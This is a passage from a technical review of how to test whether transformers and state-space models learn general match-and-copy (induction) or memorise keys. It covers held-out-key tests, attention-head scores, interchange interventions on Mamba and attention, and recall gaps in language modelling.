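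The theorem fixes the first layer, so it covers only half of the induction circuit. In the full experiments, transformers learned both heads as their error dropped, but the proof doesn't explain how. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) develops a theory of how the previous-token head emerges, using a one-layer model trained to output the previous token. GMC doesn't train for that output directly, and the head is useful only once the next layer can use what it produces. How the two heads form together in GMC remains an open question.

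Gonon and colleagues posted the benchmark on 7 February 2026, and no later paper appears to have used or criticised it. The evidence that GMC reliably produces the induction circuit therefore comes only from its designers, who tested two transformer families across a range of depths, context lengths and training settings.

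## Testing a trained model on keys and data it has not seen

Carefully designed data make shortcuts harder to learn, but a reviewer still needs to test a trained model to find out what it has learned. The first test should use held-out keys, which check directly for a memorised key set. Transfer to a different kind of data should come last because its results are the hardest to interpret.

### Held-out keys

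A held-out key is a token that never served as a key in training. It must still appear in the training data in other roles, because otherwise its embedding keeps its random starting value and the model may fail for that reason alone.

With a shared vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, a designer could split the tokens at random like this:

| Group | Tokens | Roles in training | Use after training |
|---|---|---|---|
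| Familiar keys | 6,554 | key, value, filler | baseline score |
| Held-out keys for tuning | 819 | value, filler | choosing the learning rate and checkpoint |
| Held-out keys for the final test | 819 | value, filler | reported score |

Held-out tokens should appear in training as often as the others, so the generator has to use them as filler more often than it uses the others. Each held-out token should occur at most once in a training sequence, because a repeat could train the model to match that token.

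Every key in a test sequence should come from the held-out group. If only the queried key did, a model might pick it out as the one unfamiliar key, without matching. The values should be tokens that often served as values in training, so that only the keys are new.

The reviewer then compares accuracy on held-out keys, $A_h$, with accuracy on familiar keys, $A_f$, and with the shortcut score for guessing a value from the context, $g$. The share of the model's recall that carries over to new keys is

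$$R = \frac{A_h - g}{A_f - g}$$

With 32 pairs and distinct values, $g$ is 3.1%. Suppose a model scores 99% on familiar keys. If it scores 97% on held-out keys, $R$ is 0.98 and its matching generalises almost fully to new keys. If it scores 5%, $R$ is 0.02, which indicates that it memorised the training keys.

With 10,000 independent queries, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, so even a small gap of two points is not sampling noise. The gap could still depend on which tokens were held out. Training several models, each with a different seed and a new random split, shows how much it varies.

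Values of $R$ around a half suggest partial matching, which can happen when the number of keys is similar to the number of embedding dimensions. To check this, the designer can train models with 25, 250 and 2,500 keys. By the idealised calculation used earlier, an unseen key's match in 128 dimensions should be 16%, 66% and 95% as strong as a stored key's. If held-out accuracy also rises with the number of keys, the model is probably building its matching from stored terms.

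The reviewer can run a version of this test on published MQAR models without retraining them. Half of their vocabulary, 4,096 tokens, has trained embeddings but was used only for values. The reviewer can build test sequences that draw both keys and values from that half. A model that fails has learned either a list of keys or a fixed role for each token, not general match-and-copy.

### Symbols that never appeared in training

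A stricter test uses symbols the model has not seen. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) trained models on one alphabet and tested them on another with no symbols in common. The results depended on the kind of answer the task required.

They proved that a wide enough transformer can handle unseen symbols when the answer is a number, such as +1 for two equal symbols and −1 for two different ones. The proof requires many training samples and a varied alphabet, in which no symbol is much more common than the rest.

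Transformers can fail to read a single symbol and output it if they did not see that symbol in training. For a single attention layer with very long embeddings, Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that the first steps of training do not reduce the error on an unseen symbol. Those steps add a term of the form $e_k e_k^\top$ for each training symbol $k$ to the matrix that turns an attended token into an output. An unseen symbol's embedding is almost perpendicular to every $e_k$, so the added terms contribute almost nothing to its output. These terms are a stored list of training symbols, similar to a memorised key set, but they limit what the model can copy rather than what it can match.

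Their proposed remedy for matching adds a single trainable number, $a$, to each attention head. The key-query matrix $W$ becomes $W + aI$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and the score becomes

$$x^\top (W + aI)\, y = x^\top W y + a\, x^\top y$$

The new term is large whenever $x$ and $y$ are the same vector, whether or not the symbol appeared in training. Training on some symbols can therefore raise $a$ and strengthen the match for every other symbol. A second number, $b$, does the same for the matrix that copies the attended token.

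In experiments on small reasoning tasks, these changes reduced the training data needed by about a factor of ten. They also slightly improved prediction of ordinary text. They added only 288 parameters to GPT-2, an early language model, and lowered its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small set of Wikipedia articles and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one.

The same change can help explain a failure on held-out keys. If retraining with $a$ closes the gap, the model probably had trouble matching, and if only $b$ helps, it probably had trouble copying. This diagnosis is less reliable in an induction circuit, where the head compares the query with the mark of a previous token, because the term $aI$ helps only if that mark points in roughly the same direction as the token's own embedding.

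A model's failure on entirely new symbols is poor evidence that it has memorised a set of keys, as Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) show in *Dual Process Learning*. They replaced the noun and adjective in sentences like "The dog is happy" with random embeddings, then tested whether a classifier could tell the two apart from the internal state of BERT models. The classifier's accuracy rose early in the BERT models' training and fell to chance by the end.

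A small model trained on an artificial version of the task with 10,000 tokens showed the same pattern. Its accuracy on random embeddings fell to zero, but for most training distributions it still made some use of context when familiar words swapped roles, as in "The happy is dog". A model can thus lose the ability to handle untrained embeddings but still use context for trained ones.

Anand and colleagues preserved the ability by resetting all embeddings to random values every 1,000 training steps, which gave nearly perfect accuracy on unseen tokens. A reviewer should report this test separately from the one with held-out keys, because it matters when someone adds tokens to the vocabulary later. The result can also depend on when training stopped. Boix-Adserà and colleagues, for example, trained for 1,000 passes through the data and picked the model that did best on a separate set of unseen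 symbols. This is a fair way to show what a model can learn, but the model at the end of training may do worse.

### Familiar tokens in new patterns

A model can also memorise combinations of tokens. In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) trained small transformers on 64-token sequences in which a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens occurs twice and the model has to continue the second copy. The vocabulary also had 64 tokens, and some were much more common than others in training. In the test, all were equally common and the repeated segment had 25 tokens.

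A two-layer model handled the changes in frequency and length reasonably well, while a one-layer model learned only which tokens were common. The test contained no new tokens, so it does not show how either model would handle held-out keys.

Song and colleagues restricted the repeated segments to a fixed pool. With fewer than 740 segments in the pool, models failed to learn general copying within 20,000 steps, although with a small pool they could still reach a low error on familiar segments by memorising them. A benchmark with multi-token keys therefore needs to test on held-out combinations of tokens as well as held-out tokens.

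### New classes and changed labels

Research on in-context classification uses a related pair of tests. The model receives several labelled pictures and has to label one more. It can take the label from the context or use an association stored in its weights.

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested models on new classes whose labels appeared only in the context. *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2023) also used familiar classes with swapped labels. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) set aside a fifth of its training data to test models on familiar pictures with new labels.

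The two tests rule out different solutions:

| What the model has learned | Familiar item, usual label | Familiar item, changed label | New item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored label for each item | correct | wrong | guess |
| Stored labels, limited to those in the context | correct | wrong or a guess | guess from the context |
| A memorised key set | correct | correct | guess from the context |
| General matching | correct | correct | correct |

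A recall benchmark that draws new values for every sequence already changes the labels in its ordinary test data. A model that has memorised a set of keys therefore passes the changed-label test, and only new items reveal the memorisation. The changed-label test is more useful for pretrained language models, which may have stored many pairings from natural text.

The older results show that small models of the same kind can learn either to read the context or to use stored labels, depending on the data. According to Anand and colleagues, Chan and colleagues showed that models often adopt only one of these strategies unless the data have certain properties of language. Later experiments found that a model can switch from reading the context to using stored labels if training continues long enough. These findings don't show how often recall models memorise their keys, because storing labels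 doesn't help on a recall benchmark with new values.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a hybrid strategy, context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), which is the second row of the table. A model that uses CIWL has stored the labels but relies on the context to narrow them down. Long training favours CIWL over reading labels from the context, but this bias disappears when the queried example itself appears in the context.

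Recall benchmarks normally meet that condition, because the query repeats a key exactly. This makes a late switch to stored values less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will keep working on new tokens. Using a modified version of the task from Chan and colleagues, Anand and colleagues found that models lost the ability to handle random embeddings even though in-context learning persisted for familiar ones. The new-key test is therefore worth running at several points in training, including the end.

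### Scoring the first prediction separately

When an answer has several parts, a model may need recall only for the first. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) built a test that interleaves segments of different time series. Each series is a row of vectors that follows its own fixed rule, and a label marks the start of each segment. The labels change from sequence to sequence, so a model has to learn them from the context.

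In the test, the model receives ten observations from each of up to 19 labelled series. One label then appears again, and the model has to predict the next ten observations of that series. For the first prediction, only the label indicates which series to continue. Before the second, the model receives the correct value of the first and can infer which series would have produced it, so it no longer needs the label.

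The ability to make the first prediction emerged later in training than the ability to continue the series. An average over all ten predictions would hide this gap, since a model that always gets the first one wrong and the rest right scores 90%. Daniels and colleagues found a similar gap in a translation task when they tested successive checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model.

The same problem affects recall benchmarks with multi-token values. Suppose the context contains eight three-token values that share no tokens, and the test gives the model the correct earlier tokens of a value when it predicts the next one. A model that guesses among the eight values gets the first token right 12.5% of the time. It can get the other two right by finding the previous token in the context and copying the token that followed it. Its average accuracy per token is 71%, although it never uses the query.

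The reviewer should therefore report accuracy on the first token of each value separately and compare it with the shortcut score. If the sequence also reveals the answer to each query, the reviewer should score the first query separately too, because a model can answer later ones partly by elimination.

### One-layer control models

The next step is to train a transformer with one attention layer and no convolution on the same data. If it scores as well as the deeper model, the benchmark does not require an induction circuit. One attention layer solves single-location regression, so that task fails this check. If the one-layer model scores above the shortcut score but below the deeper model, the designer has probably left a shortcut off the list. For example, one layer reached about 55% on the trigger data of Bietti and colleagues.

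GMC passes the check. Gonon and colleagues tested transformers with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers, and only the one-layer model failed to solve the task.

The control has to leave out short convolutions and shifts like H3's, since either can replace the previous-token head. The benchmark must also put keys and values in separate tokens, since a single layer can match and copy when one token contains both. The control should be small relative to the sequence length, because the proof by Sanford and colleagues rules out only one-layer transformers below a certain size. It should also be trained with as many learning rates and seeds as the main model, or its failure may only reflect poor training.

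If a one-layer control fails a task, the trained model may still have memorised its keys. The fixed-trigger model of Bietti and colleagues needed two layers, yet it reacted only to its training triggers. The control tests only whether the task needs two steps, so held-out keys are needed to test whether those steps work for any token.

A different control removes matching altogether. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) replaced the attention weights in a two-layer transformer with a plain running sum. Their recall task has 1 to 30 key-value pairs, with each count equally likely, and 127 possible values. The altered model scored 17.7%, little better than the roughly 14% expected from returning a random value from the context.

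### Transfer to a different kind of data

The last test checks whether a trained circuit also works on a different kind of data. Gonon and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on GMC and then froze its attention and feed-forward layers. They replaced the input and output embeddings with new linear maps and trained only those maps on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters.

Each Omniglot sequence shows two characters, each followed by one of five labels. One of the characters then appears again, and the model has to return its label. The labels change from sequence to sequence. Training used 50 characters and the test used 100 others.

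The transferred model reached an accuracy of 0.9 with at most a third of the computation needed by the same architecture trained from scratch. It later reached 0.99, which the model trained from scratch did not reach within its 4,000 training steps. Guessing one of the two labels in the context would score 0.5. The optimisation settings favoured the model trained from scratch, because Gonon and colleagues had tuned them for it.

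The saving does not count the training on GMC, which used about a million sequences, whereas a full Omniglot run used 128,000. The comparison therefore shows that a circuit trained on GMC is useful, but not that training on GMC first reduces the total amount of training.

Retraining the embeddings also limits what the result shows about general matching. The GMC tokens were vectors of 16 numbers, so the frozen layers may be able to match along only 16 directions. Omniglot images enter the model as vectors of 512 numbers, which the new input map can learn to project onto those directions. In that case, the circuit handles new data only after training has mapped them onto directions it already uses.

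The problem would be worse with symbols, because training could give each new symbol the embedding of an old key, and a model that had memorised a small set of keys would then seem to generalise. The Omniglot test avoids this particular problem because a single linear map has to work for 100 characters that were not used in training.

Zhong and Andreas trained only the embeddings and output layer of a two-layer transformer, leaving all the other weights at their random starting values. On their recall task, models with a width of 1,024 still reached 100% accuracy and developed attention patterns like those of induction heads. At a width of 16, accuracy was 7.5%, below the score for guessing from the context.

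This does not prove that a random model would pass the Omniglot test. The recall task used a fixed set of about 30 keys, so training could adjust the embedding of each one, and the Omniglot model was only 128 wide. But the Omniglot task is easier in that its sequences contain just two pairs. Gonon and colleagues compared their model only with one trained from scratch, so the new embeddings could explain part of its success.

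The missing control is a model of the same size with frozen random layers and trained embeddings. A second useful control would use frozen layers from a model trained on a single fixed trigger. If the GMC model clearly outperforms both, its advantage must come from what it learned on GMC.

A stricter transfer test would train nothing on the new data. The reviewer could centre the image vectors, reduce them to 16 numbers with a fixed random projection, scale them like GMC tokens, and give each label its own random 16-number vector. Four character-label pairs would fill the eight context positions used in GMC training. The correct output would be the matching label's vector multiplied by $W_V$, the fixed matrix from the GMC data, and the reviewer could count the label nearest to the model's output as its answer. Guessing among the four labels in the context would score 25%, and retrained embeddings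 could not explain a higher score.

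## Looking inside the model for the induction circuit

Testing a model on held-out keys shows whether it can match new tokens. To find out how it does so, or which part fails when it can't, a reviewer has to examine the model's attention weights, matrices and internal states.

### Three scores for attention heads

Gonon and colleagues look for the induction circuit in models trained on Gaussian Match-and-Copy (GMC), where only correlation with the query identifies the match. They use three scores between 0 and 1. Here $a_{t,s}$ is the share of attention that position $t$ gives to position $s$, and $T$ is the number of context tokens, so the query is at position $T+1$.

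The previous-token score is the average attention that positions give to the one just before them:

$$\text{previous-token score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=2}^{T+1} a_{t,\,t-1}$$

The GMC induction score is $a_{T+1,\,t_0+1}$, the attention from the query to the token after the match, where $t_0$ is the position of the match. If the match is the second of four context tokens and the query's attention weights on them are 0.05, 0.05, 0.85 and 0.05, the score is the third weight, 0.85.

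The repeat induction score doesn't need GMC data. The model receives a row of $K$ tokens twice, and the score is the average attention from each token's second occurrence to the successor of its first:

$$\text{repeat score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} a_{K+t,\,t+1}$$

An untrained head spreads its attention almost evenly over the earlier positions, so none of the scores starts at zero. With four context tokens, the shares for the previous token are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.52. The formulas that Gonon and colleagues derive give these starting values, with $K$ equal to $T$:

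| Context tokens | Previous-token score | GMC induction score | Repeat induction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 1,024 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |

(The formulas leave out the current position, but standard attention gives it a share too, which lowers the values for eight tokens to about 0.23, 0.11 and 0.08.) A previous-token score of 0.4 therefore means very little with eight tokens but a great deal with 1,024.

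Gonon and colleagues report the highest score among all heads, because one specialised head is enough for each half of the circuit. The highest score can understate a circuit that several heads share. When Bietti and colleagues trained a two-layer model with four heads per layer, one first-layer head was responsible for most of the attention to previous tokens, but all four second-layer heads shared the induction behaviour.

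### How the scores change in training

In a two-layer model trained on GMC with eight context tokens, every head still had negligible scores at step 120. By step 200, the error had dropped sharply, the first-layer heads had high previous-token scores, and the second-layer heads scored high on both induction measures. The best scores then stayed close to 1.

Gonon and colleagues found the same pattern in two transformer families and at every depth from 2 to 32 layers. With a weaker correlation or a longer context, the change came later and was more gradual. Some training settings prevented learning, but every model that solved the task had high scores. The scores also rose somewhat in the one-layer model, which never solved the task.

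A working circuit doesn't always have scores near 1, however. In *Latest Exact Match Attention*, Brösamle (2026) examined three ordinary two-layer transformers that could recall 4,096 pairs almost perfectly. In the first layer, on average 51%, 59% and 100% of the values' attention went to the key just before them. In the second layer, 93%, 84% and 69% of the queries' attention went to the correct value. Attention spread thinly over thousands of other tokens probably does little harm, because no single wrong value gets much weight.

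The average score can also hide differences between positions. Bietti and colleagues found that their previous-token head learned the first 64 positions much faster than later ones. They suggest that the head only needs to mark the first occurrence of each trigger, which usually comes early. In a recall test, a reviewer should therefore also measure the previous-token score at the values, where the circuit needs the marks.

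### The same scores on held-out keys

An attention head that has memorised a set of keys can still get a high induction score when tested on those keys. The fixed-trigger head of Bietti and colleagues, for example, would score high on its training triggers.

Measuring the score on held-out keys removes the ambiguity. In the earlier example, the key-query matrix stores only A, C, D and F. With large weights, the head's induction score is close to 1 when the query is C, but only 0.11 (one ninth) when K replaces C. A head that matches any token would score close to 1 in both cases.

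The scores can also help locate a failure. If the model gets held-out keys wrong while its induction score stays high, it finds the right position but doesn't copy the value correctly. If the induction score falls, the previous-token score at the value helps narrow down the cause. A low previous-token score means the value never received a mark for the new key. If that score is high, either the second layer can't match the key or the first layer writes a mark that the second can't use.

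This happens automatically with GMC, because every test sequence consists of new random vectors. With symbols, the reviewer has to build the test sequences, including the repeated row for the repeat score, from held-out keys.

### Reading the stored keys from the matrix

Bietti and colleagues also check a matrix directly, with what they call a memory-recall probe. For each token $k$ in a set $S$, the probe finds the embedding $e_j$ that the trained key-query matrix $W$ scores highest against the mark $m_k$:

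$$R = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S} \mathbf{1}\left\{\arg\max_{j}\; e_j^\top W m_k = k\right\}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the token's own embedding comes first and 0 otherwise, so $R$ is the share of tokens that match their own marks.

The result depends on the choice of $S$. For fixed triggers, Bietti and colleagues included only those triggers in $S$, which they note makes the test easier. A matrix that stores A, C, D and F scores 100% on those four letters but about 15% on the whole alphabet, plus any letters it gets right by chance. A reviewer can find a memorised key set by running the probe on the whole vocabulary and listing the tokens that fail.

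The probe records only which match ranks first. In the earlier idealised calculation with 65 stored keys and 128 dimensions, an unseen key would usually pass despite having a third of a stored key's strength. The strengths $e_k^\top W m_k$ are therefore worth reporting as well.

A good result for one matrix doesn't show that the whole circuit works. When Bietti and colleagues trained only the output matrix, it learned the right associations, but the model's predictions stayed poor. Conversely, when they trained all the layers together, the probe result for the output matrix got slightly worse late in training. They suspect the model had begun to combine its layers in a way their constructed matrices don't describe.

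The probe is easiest to use in Bietti and colleagues' simplified model, which has one head per layer and fixed random embeddings. With more heads and layers, the same association can end up in different places in different training runs. They point out that finding it then usually takes causal methods, which change part of the computation and measure the effect on the answer.

### Corrupting a key and restoring one state

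Arora and colleagues apply such a method in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*. An interchange intervention copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. On the familiar example, it works like this:

1. Run the model on "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" and save the state at every position after the first layer. The correct answer is 3.
2. Replace the first C with K, giving "A 2 K 3 F 9 D 1 C". The query now has no match, and the probability of 3 falls.
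3. Run the corrupted sequence again, but overwrite the state at one position with the saved one. Measure whether the probability of 3 recovers.

In a model with an induction circuit, restoring the value at position 4 brings the answer back, because the saved state contains both the 3 and its mark for C. Restoring the key at position 3 doesn't help, because the 3 would still have a mark for K. Restoring the query doesn't help either, because the first layer hasn't yet moved the answer to the query's position.

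If the answer returns at the query, the first layer must already have retrieved it and written it there, which Arora and colleagues call direct retrieval. If it returns at the key, the second layer does all of the retrieval.

They used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, with separate keys and values, and sequences of 32 pairs followed by a divider and one query. Each model had two layers and trained on about 100,000 sequences. The team tried widths from 16 to 256 and chose the best learning rate for each. Besides attention and Mamba, the comparison included Based, which combines short convolutions with linear attention, and DeltaNet, a linear-attention model that partly erases a key's old value before writing a new one. At width 256, the correct answer had these probabilities (in percent):

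| Model | Original | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

Guessing among the 32 values would give 3.1% accuracy, so corrupting the key removes nearly all recall. One position restores almost all of it, and the other two restore almost none.

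The position was usually the same at other widths. The main exception was Mamba at width 32, where restoring the key brought the probability back to 70.9%, compared with 74.4% originally, so the second layer did the retrieval. Hyena, a model built on long convolutions, also recovered at the query but reached only 29.9% at best, and H3 barely learned the task.

The difference also appears in one-layer models. Attention and Based failed with a single layer, while Mamba got 96.25% of the answers right with one layer and 91.25% with two.

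These interventions trace the route from the key to the answer, but they don't show whether that route works for new tokens, because the test keys came from the same vocabulary as the training keys.

### What Mamba's short convolution does

Mamba retrieves the answer in one layer, but that finding doesn't show what happens inside the layer. Mamba's short convolution normally mixes each position with the three before it. Arora and colleagues trained versions with shorter convolutions, down to one that covers only the current token, and versions with no convolution. Recall was close to zero until the convolution covered two tokens, the current one and the previous one.

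Arora and colleagues then repeated the intervention on the output of the convolution. In nine of the ten models that had learned the task to some degree, the answer returned at the next key. In the example, this is F, whose convolution covers both the C and the 3. In the other model, the answer returned at the value. They conclude that Mamba performs induction after all, with the convolution bringing a key and its value together and the state-space part retrieving the value later.

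The convolution's importance depends partly on training. Boesch and Wee tested small one-layer models with and without it, keeping memory size fixed. With 32 pairs and the same learning rate throughout, the convolution raised a gated version of DeltaNet from 51.8% to 98.3%, and Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, from 15.1% to 59.2%.

Okpekpe and Orvieto had objected that better learning rates recover much of Mamba's recall without the convolution, so Boesch and Wee tried several learning rates. Gated DeltaNet then reached 87.0% without the convolution, compared with 99.9% with it, so most of the original gap came from the training settings. Mamba-2 without the convolution never got above 17.2%. Unless the reviewer also retunes the reduced model, a failure of recall after removing a component is therefore not good evidence that the component matters.

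### Associative Treecall

In ordinary recall the value always comes right after its key, so a model can link them by position alone. Arora and colleagues designed Associative Treecall to remove this regularity. A random grammar builds each sequence as a tree, where the symbols in each group share a parent at the group's right-hand end. The model is then given one symbol and must return its parent, which may be several tokens away. Their English comparison is "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", where the answer is John however many words separate John from the chicken.

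With a vocabulary of 20 symbols, the architectures mostly used the same mechanisms as before. Attention and Based recovered the answer mainly at the value (here, the parent), while Mamba and DeltaNet retrieved it directly.

Removing Mamba's convolution had destroyed its ability to do ordinary recall, but on Treecall the reduced model still scored 93.4% at width 256, slightly above Based. Its answers now returned mainly at the value, as in a transformer. Mamba can therefore learn either route, and which one it learns depends on the task as well as the architecture.

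Arora and colleagues also kept 20% of the possible query–answer pairs out of training. Attention at width 256 scored 95.6% on familiar pairs and 68.1% on new ones. BaseConv, a simple convolutional model, used induction on familiar pairs but much less on new ones, and it barely generalised. Mamba, which used direct retrieval, generalised considerably better. Arora and colleagues conclude that induction was not the more general of the two mechanisms.

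All 20 symbols were familiar, so this does not test held-out keys. The grammar also makes some pairings more common than others, so memorising the common ones helps. The BaseConv result is still a useful warning, because intervening on familiar data alone would have revealed an induction mechanism but not how narrow it was.

### Another mechanism or a shortcut

Whether a solution is a shortcut depends on what it can match, not on which components do the matching. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, describe how a single Mamba layer can perform match-and-copy. In a simplified version, the convolution supplies each position with its own token's vector $x_t$ and the previous one, $x_{t-1}$. The layer adds their product to its memory:

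$$H_t = H_{t-1} + x_t\, x_{t-1}^\top$$

When a query $q$ arrives, the layer multiplies the memory by it:

$$H_t\, q = \sum_{\tau \le t} x_\tau \,\big(x_{\tau-1}^\top q\big)$$

If different tokens have perpendicular vectors of length 1, the bracket is 1 where the previous token equals the query and 0 elsewhere. After "C 3 F 9", the memory holds 3 under C, F under 3, and 9 under F, so the query C returns 3. The formula works for any token. The convolution replaces the previous-token head, and multiplying by the query replaces the induction head.

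Koren and colleagues looked for this mechanism in a simplified linear Mamba they had trained on multi-query associative recall (MQAR). They compared the formula with the products of matrices that determine the output, because very different individual matrices can produce the same behaviour. As the formula predicts, the model compared the query only with the stored previous tokens and copied only the tokens that followed them. They could also project the memory back onto the vocabulary and read off the pairs from the context.

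The part of the key-query product that compares tokens was more complicated than the identity matrix, which would match every token with itself. Koren and colleagues explain that the extra structure helps the model distinguish keys from values. The model could therefore be matching only tokens in the half of MQAR's vocabulary that serves as keys. A reviewer could check which tokens match themselves by adapting the memory-recall probe to this product.

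The evidence for the full, nonlinear Mamba is less direct. Its recall accuracy varies with model size nearly as the linear theory predicts, but Koren and colleagues leave open whether it uses the same mechanism.

A missing induction head is thus no proof of a shortcut, and direct retrieval is no proof of general matching. The hand-built H3 solution with one head per key also finds the answer in a single layer. If it formed the first layer of a larger model, the answer would return at the query, exactly as with a general one-layer match. To separate these cases, the reviewer has to combine the intervention with a test on held-out keys:

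| Where the answer returns | Held-out keys succeed | Held-out keys fail |
|---|---|---|
| At the value | general induction circuit | induction circuit limited to certain keys |
| At the query | general matching by another mechanism | memorised key set in another mechanism |

(A failure can also come from the copying step, which the head scores can detect in a transformer.)

Boesch and Wee use a simpler control that works for any architecture. They reassign the values to different keys in the test sequences and measure how often the model still gives the original value. A model that retrieves from the context should do so only at chance level. The control rules out strategies that favour certain values regardless of their keys but, like the changed-label test, it can't detect a memorised key set.

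### Matching codes that can be read directly

Ordinary attention always gives some weight to irrelevant tokens, which makes the route information takes harder to trace. Brösamle's version of attention, published in September 2026, removes this difficulty by making every attention weight 0 or 1. Each position has an address code and a search code, each with 64 entries of +1 or −1. A position attends only to the latest earlier position whose address code matches its own search code in every entry. If there is no match, it receives zeros.

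Brösamle trained three two-layer models on sequences with eight pairs, drawn from 4,096 keys and 4,096 separate values. They still recalled more than 99.5% of the values when a sequence contained 4,096 pairs. The codes show how they did it:

- In the first layer, all the keys had the same address code, and more than 99.5% of the values searched for that code. The latest position with this code is the key just before the value, so the head found the previous token without using positions.
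- In the second layer, the address code at a value depended almost entirely on the key before it. For over 99% of the keys it was the same in two different sequences. The models used about 4,100 distinct codes for the 4,096 keys, so nearly every key had a code of its own.
- When a key returned as the query, its search code led to the correct value between 99.4% and 99.8% of the time, which matched the models' accuracy on those sequences.

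This account also predicts that when a key occurs several times with different values, which never happened in training, the model will return the latest one. Brösamle tested this with 64 keys that each had four values. On average, the models gave the latest value 99.6% of the probability, compared with 52.8% for ordinary transformers.

The shared address code in the first layer relies on keys being separate from values. If a token from the value half served as a key, it might lack that code, and the next token would then attend to some earlier key instead.

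Brösamle didn't test swapped roles or held-out keys. Each of the 4,096 keys appeared about 400,000 times in training, so the models may have learned every code separately or may have found a rule that also works for new tokens. To find out, a reviewer could give a model a held-out key and compare the key's search code with the address code at the key's value. Two unrelated codes agree in about 32 of their 64 entries. If these two agreed in 60, the model would still retrieve nothing, but the reviewer would know it had learned most of the match.

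## What stricter tests change in comparisons of architectures

In *Zoology* (2023), Arora and colleagues found that H3 recalls earlier phrases in ordinary text less well than attention does, even though it had nearly matched attention on associative recall, with a score of 99.8%.

### The recall gap in ordinary text

The researchers trained 17 language models on the Pile, a large text dataset. The models covered five architectures and had between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. To find predictions that call for recall, they looked for pairs of neighbouring tokens that occur twice in the same passage. If a passage mentions Tim Rice twice, the second "Rice" counts as a recalled token, because a model can find the earlier "Tim" and copy what followed it.

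A model can complete some pairs without looking back. It has seen "of the" so often in training that its weights are enough. The team therefore counted a token as recalled only if its pair had occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data. Recalled tokens made up 6.4% of the text. The perplexities (lower is better) show how the smaller models did on them:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | All tokens | Recalled tokens | Other tokens |
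|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 125 | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| Hyena | 158 | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 |
| RWKV | 169 | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 |
| H3 | 168 | 12.06 | 6.75 | 12.60 |

On other tokens the four models are nearly level. On recalled tokens, the perplexity of H3 is three times that of attention. The share of the overall gap that comes from recalled tokens is

$$\text{share} = \frac{f \cdot \Delta_{\text{recalled}}}{\Delta_{\text{all}}}$$

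where $f$ is the fraction of tokens that are recalled and each $\Delta$ is a difference in log perplexity from attention. For Hyena, $0.064 \times 0.84 = 0.054$, against an overall difference of 0.052, so recalled tokens account for the whole gap. Across the models without attention, the average share was 82%. Size did not make up for the weakness. A 70-million-parameter attention model had a perplexity of 2.41 on recalled tokens, while a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters had 3.43.

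Arora and colleagues also tested whether recall was the cause. They added three attention layers to BaseConv, their simple convolutional model, but let these layers act only at tokens that had already occurred in the sequence. At about 360 million parameters, perplexity on recalled tokens fell from 5.98 to 2.35, close to the 1.98 of a full attention model. When the same layers acted at random tokens, perplexity was 6.17.

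The frequency filter rules out pairs that a model could have memorised whole, much as a synthetic benchmark does by drawing new values for every sequence. But it still allows pairs with familiar keys. "Tim Rice" may be a rare pair, but "Tim" is a common word, and a model that performs recall only after common first names would do well on such pairs. A text measure closer to a held-out-key test would also filter by how often the pair's first token occurs.

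Newer models still show the gap. In 2026, Lindqvist and Orvieto applied the same filter to a different collection of web text, where 1.7% of tokens qualified. They also looked at the second mention of rare tokens. When the first mention was at least 512 tokens back, the linear-attention models had a loss 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher than standard attention if the same token came before both mentions, which is the case where match-and-copy would help most. The difference was only 0.02 to 0.20 nats if a different token came before the second mention.

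Ordinary question answering can hide differences in recall between architectures. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answers in the supporting documents, so models had to read the new answers from the context. Standard attention produced the new answer 16.4% of the time when given the original question, and Kimi Delta Attention, the strongest of the linear models, did so 14.4% of the time. Their scores rose to 73.8% and 60.3% when the prompt was instead the four words just before the answer in the document.

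### What MQAR revealed

MQAR, which has many queries and a large vocabulary, reproduced the gap that had not appeared in the older recall tests. In two-layer models, attention with a width of 64 solved it at every sequence length. H3, Hyena and RWKV exceeded 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the sequence length.

MQAR tests models on their training keys, so these models' failure on it is not direct evidence that they had passed the older tests with a memorised key set. It could still be indirect evidence if memorising keys doesn't scale. The hand-built H3 solution with one head per key, for instance, would need 4,096 heads. But if this explained the failure, the width a model needs should depend on the number of possible keys. The width needed depended on sequence length, while the number of possible keys never changed.

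Arora and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this better. A convolution applies the same filter to every sequence, so the model has to handle each distance that can separate a key from its query, and longer sequences contain more distances. When they gave BaseConv a filter computed from the input, with a spike at the distance between matching tokens, the model width it needed hardly grew with sequence length. The older tests covered only a few distances, so models may have passed them using a shortcut based on distance. But longer sequences also contained more pairs to remember, which could explain part of the same result.

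### The comparison on Gaussian Match-and-Copy

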